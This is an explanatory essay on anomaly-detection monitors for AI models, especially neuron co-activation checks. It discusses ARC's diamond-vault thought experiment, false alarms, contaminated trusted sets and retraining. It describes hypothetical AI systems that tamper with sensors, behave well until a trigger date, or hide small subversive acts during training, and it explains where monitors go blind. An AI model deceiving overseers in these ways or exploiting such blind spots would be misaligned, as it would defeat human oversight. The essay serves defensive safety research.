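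A co-activation check needs a stable pattern, but units that stay highly connected on every text are the least likely to distinguish one text from another. A monitor would need pairs of units that reliably fire together on harmless text and stop doing so on the text it is meant to catch.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing a monitor when they tried to detect false statements. They paired 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, with true and false answers to make 5,918 examples. A probe on the correlation graph classified these more accurately than methods that read activations, by up to 9.73%. Some of the gain may come from using more of the text, because the graph covered every token, while the activation probe they trained for comparison used only the last one.

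The researchers also compared the graphs directly and found that, for more than 80% of the questions, graphs for two true answers or two false answers were more alike on average than graphs for a true and a false answer. This may partly be because true answers to the same question are often worded similarly. The researchers supplied all the answers, so the test shows whether a model processes true and false text differently, not whether its graph changes when it makes something up.

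*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that take both pictures and text. In all three models, a classifier trained on correlation graphs identified hallucinated responses (those with invented content) better than one trained on the words of the question and answer. The paper presents this as evidence that the graphs contain relevant information and doesn't claim that the classifier is a competitive detector. The comparison with words also doesn't show whether the graphs work better than ordinary activations.

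Both graph studies trained their classifiers on labelled examples of what they wanted to detect, which the operator of a mechanistic anomaly detector doesn't have. Without labels, an engineer could record the normal range of each correlation on trusted texts and flag a text that falls outside many of these ranges, as Sastry and Oore did for pictures. Short prompts would be a problem because, with 20 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard error of about 0.23, so many pairs would appear correlated or uncorrelated by chance.

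## False alarms on harmless novelty, and failures that leave the pattern intact

In use, a monitor will encounter harmless inputs unlike any in the trusted set, and the model will process some of them in new ways. If the monitor flags every such case, operators will either face many false alarms or keep the model from doing anything new. The monitor will also miss any failure in which every tracked pair of neurons keeps its usual pattern.

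### Novelty that does no harm

Suppose a model learns to guard a diamond in a world without robbers, where the diamond stays on camera because nobody touches it. After deployment a robber arrives, and the model builds a wall to stop him. In a 2022 post, ARC accepted that a detector might flag the wall just as it would flag tampering with the cameras, since neither had kept the diamond on camera in training. A commenter thought this would be the typical case. For instance, someone who asks an AI for a new cancer drug has no earlier cures to compare it with, so the drug can't work "for the normal reason".

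A change of date can cause the same problem. Xu gave Filan the example of a model that saw only dates before 2024 in training and is still running in 2024. Any neuron that responds to the year stayed constant on the trusted set and may now change. Filan added that a change like this can affect much else. He mentioned Bing's Sydney chatbot, whose users insisted that the year was 2023, something no user had said in training.

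A model can handle some new inputs with mechanisms it already has. If a model has learned to add, and it uses the same procedure on two numbers larger than any it has seen, Xu would not want an alarm. He would not want one either if an AI journalist covered an unfamiliar kind of coup and still described what its cameras showed. If the journalist starts inventing events, it has switched to a different mechanism.

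Filan objected that an AI running an army has to think about new problems when it faces its first mutiny, and that this thinking may share only very general habits of reasoning with its earlier work. At that level of generality, an AI waiting for a chance to seize power is also doing the same thing before and after the chance arrives. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

How general a co-activation check is depends largely on which units it compares. Neurons that respond to particular words will form new combinations on almost any new subject. Units that respond to something like "describing a scene" would be more stable, but there is no simple way to make a network have them.

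### Inspecting whatever is new

Xu divides the problem in two. In the in-distribution version, new inputs are independent samples from the same fixed distribution as the trusted set. In the out-of-distribution version, the world has changed. For the first version he has a simple procedure:

1. List every mechanism that was at work on the trusted set.
2. Flag any input on which the model uses a mechanism that isn't on the list.
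3. Have people inspect the flagged case.
4. If it is harmless, add it to the list. If it isn't, retrain the model.

The false alarm rate should then fall as the trusted set grows. Suppose a harmless mechanism occurs with probability p. It causes a false alarm on the next input only if it was absent from all N trusted inputs and is present now, which has a probability of:

p(1 − p)^N

This probability is tiny for common mechanisms, because the trusted set will already contain them, and for extremely rare ones, because they rarely occur. The worst case is p = 1/(N + 1), which gives about 0.37/N. With a million trusted inputs, that is one false alarm in 2.7 million, consistent with Xu's estimate that the rate is on the order of 1/N.

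The bound applies to one mechanism. A thousand harmless mechanisms, each at the worst possible frequency, would together cause a false alarm on about one input in 2,700. Doubling N still halves the bound, but with an endless supply of ever rarer mechanisms, the actual rate falls more slowly than 1/N.

This matters for pairs because a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million of them. Even after a million trusted inputs, a harmless input could contain up to three new breaks on average, so flagging every new break is impractical. The engineer can instead flag an input only if its total score is higher than those of all N held-out inputs. For inputs from the same distribution, this keeps the false alarm rate at about 1/(N + 1), however many mechanisms exist. However, one important break may not raise the score enough to trigger the alarm.

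The procedure can also catch very rare failures. If a model acts against its users once in a billion inputs, a million trusted inputs have only a 0.1% chance of containing an example. The failure will almost certainly be missing from the list, so it will count as new when it happens. If the rate were one in 10,000, the trusted set would contain about a hundred examples, and people would probably have noticed some of them while preparing the set.

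At one false alarm per million inputs, a service that handles ten million inputs a day would flag about ten harmless ones daily, which a small team could inspect. If real failures are rarer still, most flags would be false, as the base-rate calculation showed. Xu's procedure assumes that people have time to inspect each case and can recognise a bad one. In the vault, the flagged picture shows a diamond, so looking at the output isn't enough to recognise the failure.

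### When the distribution shifts

The 1/(N + 1) guarantee holds only if the new input is interchangeable with the trusted ones. Suppose none of a million trusted inputs mentions 2024, and from 1 January nearly every input does. The false alarm rate can then jump from one in a million to almost 100%. Adding another million trusted inputs from the previous year would not prevent this.

If the new date always changes the same few neurons, people need to inspect only one case before adding the change to the list. But the entry has to be narrow, because if the monitor ignores those neurons from then on, it will also miss part of any failure that the new year triggers. If unrelated new situations kept arising, each would need its own inspection.

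Keenan and colleagues mention another option, adjusting the alarm threshold according to the scores of recent inputs. This would reduce the alarms after a harmless shift without any inspection, but the monitor would also stop flagging bad behaviour that had become common enough to raise the recent scores.

The tests on quirky models included a shift of this kind, from easy trusted questions to hard test questions. But the AUROC figures that Johnston and colleagues report don't measure how many false alarms the shift would cause, because they compare Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions. Suppose the average anomaly score is 10 on Alice's easy questions, 20 on her hard ones and 30 on Bob's hard ones. The AUROC could be high, but a threshold of 15, which looks sensible on the trusted set, would flag most of Alice's hard questions.

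How much false alarms matter depends on the use. ARC suggested that if the aim is to catch a model that only pretends to be well behaved, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and supervise it more closely. That doesn't work when the AI has to respond to the unfamiliar situation, such as a robber already in the vault.

### "For the normal reason", but safe "for any reason"

Filan followed with a stranger case, in which the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building walls. He answered by narrowing what the detector examines. The diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason, which is that it is there, but it may be there for any reason. Christiano answered the cancer example similarly. The patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, but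 can stay healthy for an unusual one.

The simplest way to do this would be to leave planning out. For example, one network could propose an action, a second could predict what the cameras will show, and a third could decide whether the picture contains a diamond. A detector that covers only the second and third networks wouldn't raise an alarm over chess planning. Filan objected that a single network trained as a whole doesn't have these parts labelled, and finding them may be as hard as the original problem. Xu didn't think this version particularly plausible either.

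His more careful version is the test he applied to the five levers. Levers 1 to 3 build the wall, lever 4 turns on the camera's signal, and lever 5 turns on the scale's. The test is whether an explanation that accounts for each reading separately must also account for both being on together.

A pair check could approximate this. Suppose the network has one unit each for the wall, the diamond, the camera and the scale, and the wall unit never fired in training.

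| Levers flipped | Cost | Wall | Diamond | Camera | Scale | Broken pairs among the last three | Wall unit fires for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 and 5 | $2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| All five | $5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A monitor that tracks only the diamond, camera and scale units flags the tampering but not the wall. If it also tracks the wall unit, it flags both. To allow the diamond to be safe "for any reason", an engineer therefore has to leave out everything that happens before the diamond unit, and can't do this precisely without knowing which unit that is. Tracking only later layers might be a rough substitute, but only if the network finishes planning before it predicts the sensor readings.

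Xu's test might flag the plan in the last row even though the diamond is safe. Xu thought it didn't matter if levers 4 and 5 were flipped as well, since the wall still protects the diamond. But an explanation could account for the camera through lever 4 and the scale through lever 5 and leave out the wall, so it would never have to account for both being on. This false alarm would be harmless in a search for cheap plans, because the wall alone costs $2 less.

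### Doubts about the proposal

The former ARC researcher who became sceptical of its programme describes a related idea, which relies on tampering being fragile. Removing part of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the sensors will agree that it is gone. Removing part of a tampering plan may make the sensors disagree, with one showing a diamond and another an empty vault. He thinks the idea is clever but has several doubts about it, which can be examined using variations on Xu's levers.

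| Plan | What is removed | Camera | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the wall | Lever 3 | No diamond | No diamond | Correctly passed |
| Tamper with both sensors | Lever 5 | Diamond | No diamond | Correctly flagged |
| Pay someone to tamper with both | The payment | No diamond | No diamond | Missed |
| Build the wall and guard both sensors against a robber who tampers | The wall and the guard on the scale | No diamond | Diamond | False alarm |

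In the last row, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the reading on the unguarded scale. An entirely honest plan can therefore produce contradictory sensor readings when part of it is missing. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

For the third row, ARC's answer would be to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation has to include two facts, that the accomplice tampers with the camera and that he tampers with the scale, and removing only one of them makes the sensors disagree. The former researcher never understood how this should work. An explanation of an honest defence depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether removing that would also make the sensors disagree. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal. The number of subsets to try also doubles with each additional action, though he expects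 a good search could handle this.

More broadly, he doubts that any boundary will separate tampering from harmless novelty. In his example, a robber releases a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in training, to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm to shoot down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. He finds it hard to believe that a detector could class this defence as usual and still class tampering as unusual.

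He suspected that much smaller changes would be enough, and that a detector might raise an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drilling machine. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in more outlandish situations. As he points out, nobody can settle this for a detector that doesn't exist, but an engineer could test a co-activation check by leaving one type of drill out of the trusted set, running the held-out cases and counting the flags.

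### Bad behaviour in the trusted set

If the trusted set contains examples of a failure, the monitor learns to treat that failure as normal and can miss it once in use.

Suppose A fires on 1,000 of 10,000 trusted inputs, and the engineer tracks the pair A → B only if B also fires on at least 99% of those 1,000. If five of them come from a backdoor that activates A without B, B fires on 99.5% and the pair stays on the list. If 20 do, the figure is 98% and the monitor stops tracking the pair. Those 20 inputs are only 0.2% of the trusted set, but they are enough to remove the pair that would have revealed the backdoor.

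Keenan and colleagues measured this effect on their own detector, which compares how small weight changes affect the model's behaviour on a new input and on the trusted inputs. They used a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier and added pictures containing the trigger to the trusted set. One version of the detector averages over all trusted pictures, and another uses only the best-matching class.

| Contamination of the trusted set | AUROC, all pictures | AUROC, best-matching class |
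|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Contamination hurt detection only when it involved the same mechanism as the attack. The second version was affected more, perhaps because the triggered pictures were concentrated in one class and made up a large share of it. Random noise in the trusted pictures could do more harm, reducing the second version's AUROC to 0.717 at the highest level tested, while the first version's stayed at 0.985.

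The same pattern appears in other fields. *IMPACT* (2026), a study of time-series anomalies, put some of the test anomalies into the training data, at rates from 2% to 10%. Existing detectors then accepted similar anomalies as normal, and their performance fell steadily as the rate rose. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) warns that a detector can perform well in a clean test and still be unreliable because someone corrupted its training data.

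Keenan and colleagues' detector still reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted pictures, few enough for people to check each one closely by hand. A pair record can't rely on so small a set, because even showing that a pair breaks on fewer than three in 1,000 of A's firings takes about 1,000 of them.

Close examination may not be enough either, since people have to trust the mechanism behind each output as well as the output itself. Xu asked how anyone would know that a clean set is clean. His tentative answer starts with a model whose weights are still random. Such a model can't carry out a coherent plan to fool the sensors, so if a diamond appears on camera while the model is in charge, the diamond is there. People could then ask whether the diamond appears for the same reason under a later, more capable model. Xu told Filan that he didn't quite know how this would work.

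### Betrayal by the usual process

A model might also behave well throughout training for a bad reason. Suppose it always chooses the action that it works out will bring it the most power in the long run. While people are watching closely, that means being helpful, but one day it means betraying them. The former ARC researcher thinks it is natural to say that the model acted for the same reason both times. A narrower definition of "the same reason" might catch the betrayal, but it would also cause more false alarms on harmless novelty.

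Christiano replied to a similar objection, in the comments on ARC's post, that the reasoning may be the same but one of its conclusions has changed. In training, the model's reasoning covers whether to tell the truth or turn on its users, and always comes out in favour of the truth. An explanation could replace this conclusion with a constant and still account for everything the model did in training. When the model lies, that explanation no longer accounts for its answer, so Christiano's test would flag the answer.

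This reply works only if the conclusion really was constant. The former researcher notes that a deceptive model may already have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed. Suppose unit U fires when the model expects to be caught and unit C fires when it cooperates. Both fire on 99% of trusted inputs. On the other 1%, the model does something minor without being caught, and both are silent. When it later does something terrible, both are silent again, so the units still fire or stay silent together, as they did many times in the trusted data.

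### Day 50 and other changed constants

The clearest example of a constant conclusion is an AI that waits until day 50 to turn against people. Its training ends on day 40, so the unit that represents "before day 50" fires on every trusted input.

Pair statistics contain no information about this unit. If K is the constant unit and B any other, P(K) = 1 and P(K and B) = P(B), so the covariance is:

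P(K and B) − P(K) × P(B) = P(B) − P(B) = 0

The phi coefficient is undefined because its denominator includes the number of inputs on which K is silent, which is zero. Mahalanobis distance also fails, because K has no variance. If the engineer drops directions without variance, K has no effect on the distance. Shrinkage keeps K, but its effect is too small to stand out. With λ = 0.1 and an average variance of 1, K gets an artificial variance of 0.1, so switching from 1 to 0 adds 10 to the squared distance. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the squared distance normally varies by about 91 from one input to the next.

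A separate check for changed constants avoids these problems. It should cover units that never fired on the trusted set as well as those that always did. On day 50, K stops firing and the alarm goes off, even if nobody knows what K represents or what the model is about to do.

One of Johnston and colleagues' scores, the count of new autoencoder features, does half of such a check. It would detect a feature for "day 50 or later" switching on, but not one for "before day 50" switching off. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance on activations, so in those tests the two methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. They should differ most when a trigger depends on a single constant, but none of the tasks had such a trigger.

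Checking constant units brings back false alarms on harmless dates. The check can't distinguish the first input from 2024 from the first input from day 50, so someone has to inspect them. Xu accepted that flagging every changed constant would produce too many alarms once the distribution shifts. Even without a shift, the same 0.37/N bound allows a false alarm rate of up to about 1.8% with 500 constant units and 10,000 trusted inputs.

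The check also works only if the model has a single neuron that responds clearly to the change. A network might represent the day as a number, which ranges from 1 to 40 in training, and compare it with 50 in a later layer. If one ReLU neuron computes max(0, day − 49), it outputs 0 through day 49 and 1 on day 50, so the check works. If the comparison is spread over many neurons that each change slightly, perhaps none of them crosses its threshold.

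### Units that nobody tracked

Some failures go undetected because the monitor records the wrong layer. On Mistral's multiplication task, Johnston and colleagues' Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 1.000 in layer 25 but averaged 0.857 over the layers they tested. An engineer who had recorded only one of the weaker layers would have missed many of Bob's answers.

The rules for choosing pairs create another gap. Requiring at least 100 firings per neuron sensibly discards unreliable pairs, but a neuron that detects a backdoor trigger may never fire on the trusted set, so the filter would remove the neuron that matters most. Its effects may still show up in pairs further along the network. If they don't, only a check for changed constants would detect it, so it is worth applying that check to all units, including those with no usable pairs. This takes little storage, since a layer of 4,096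 neurons needs only 4,096 entries.

Operators cannot rely on detectors that read activations to withstand deliberate evasion, according to the research that Keenan and colleagues review.

### After retraining

Recorded pairs can become outdated after retraining because they describe the old weights. Suppose B's activation is usually about 0.6 when A fires, and the firing threshold is 0.5. If retraining lowers B's activation to 0.45 and the next layer adjusts to compensate, the outputs stay the same but the pair appears to break on nearly every input. Retraining can also create reliable new pairs, and breaks in these will go unnoticed because nobody has recorded those pairs.

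It is not yet known how many pairs survive retraining. Johnston and colleagues recorded their trusted activations after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well a record made before fine-tuning would have worked. But they used sparse autoencoders trained on the original model, and these still worked on the fine-tuned versions. On Llama's addition and multiplication tasks, counting new features gave an average AUROC of at least 0.998. The features an engineer tracks may therefore remain useful after modest retraining, even if the recorded frequencies do not.

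It is safest to record the pairs again after any change to the weights, including retraining after a real alarm. This takes little compute, since it only requires running the trusted inputs through the new model. It is harder to decide whether those inputs can still be trusted, because people chose them when the old model behaved well on them, and the new model may not. The harmless cases that people added after inspection need the same check.

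A lasting change in the inputs can also make the record out of date, even if the weights stay the same. Filan gave the example of an AI improving the health of the two people who watch its camera feeds, or helping them talk to each other. Their judgements become more accurate and agree more often, so a correlation changes for a good reason. Xu replied that this is manageable if changes are slow enough for people to check that all is well and then redefine normal behaviour.

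If someone adds a sixth camera to a system with five, for example, the old definition covers only the first five, and the AI will ignore the sixth when choosing its actions. People need a new trusted set that includes all six, and they can use the first five to check it. If they replaced every camera at once, they would have nothing to check the new ones against. An engineer could handle retraining the same way, by keeping the old model and its record in service until people have checked the new model on the trusted inputs.
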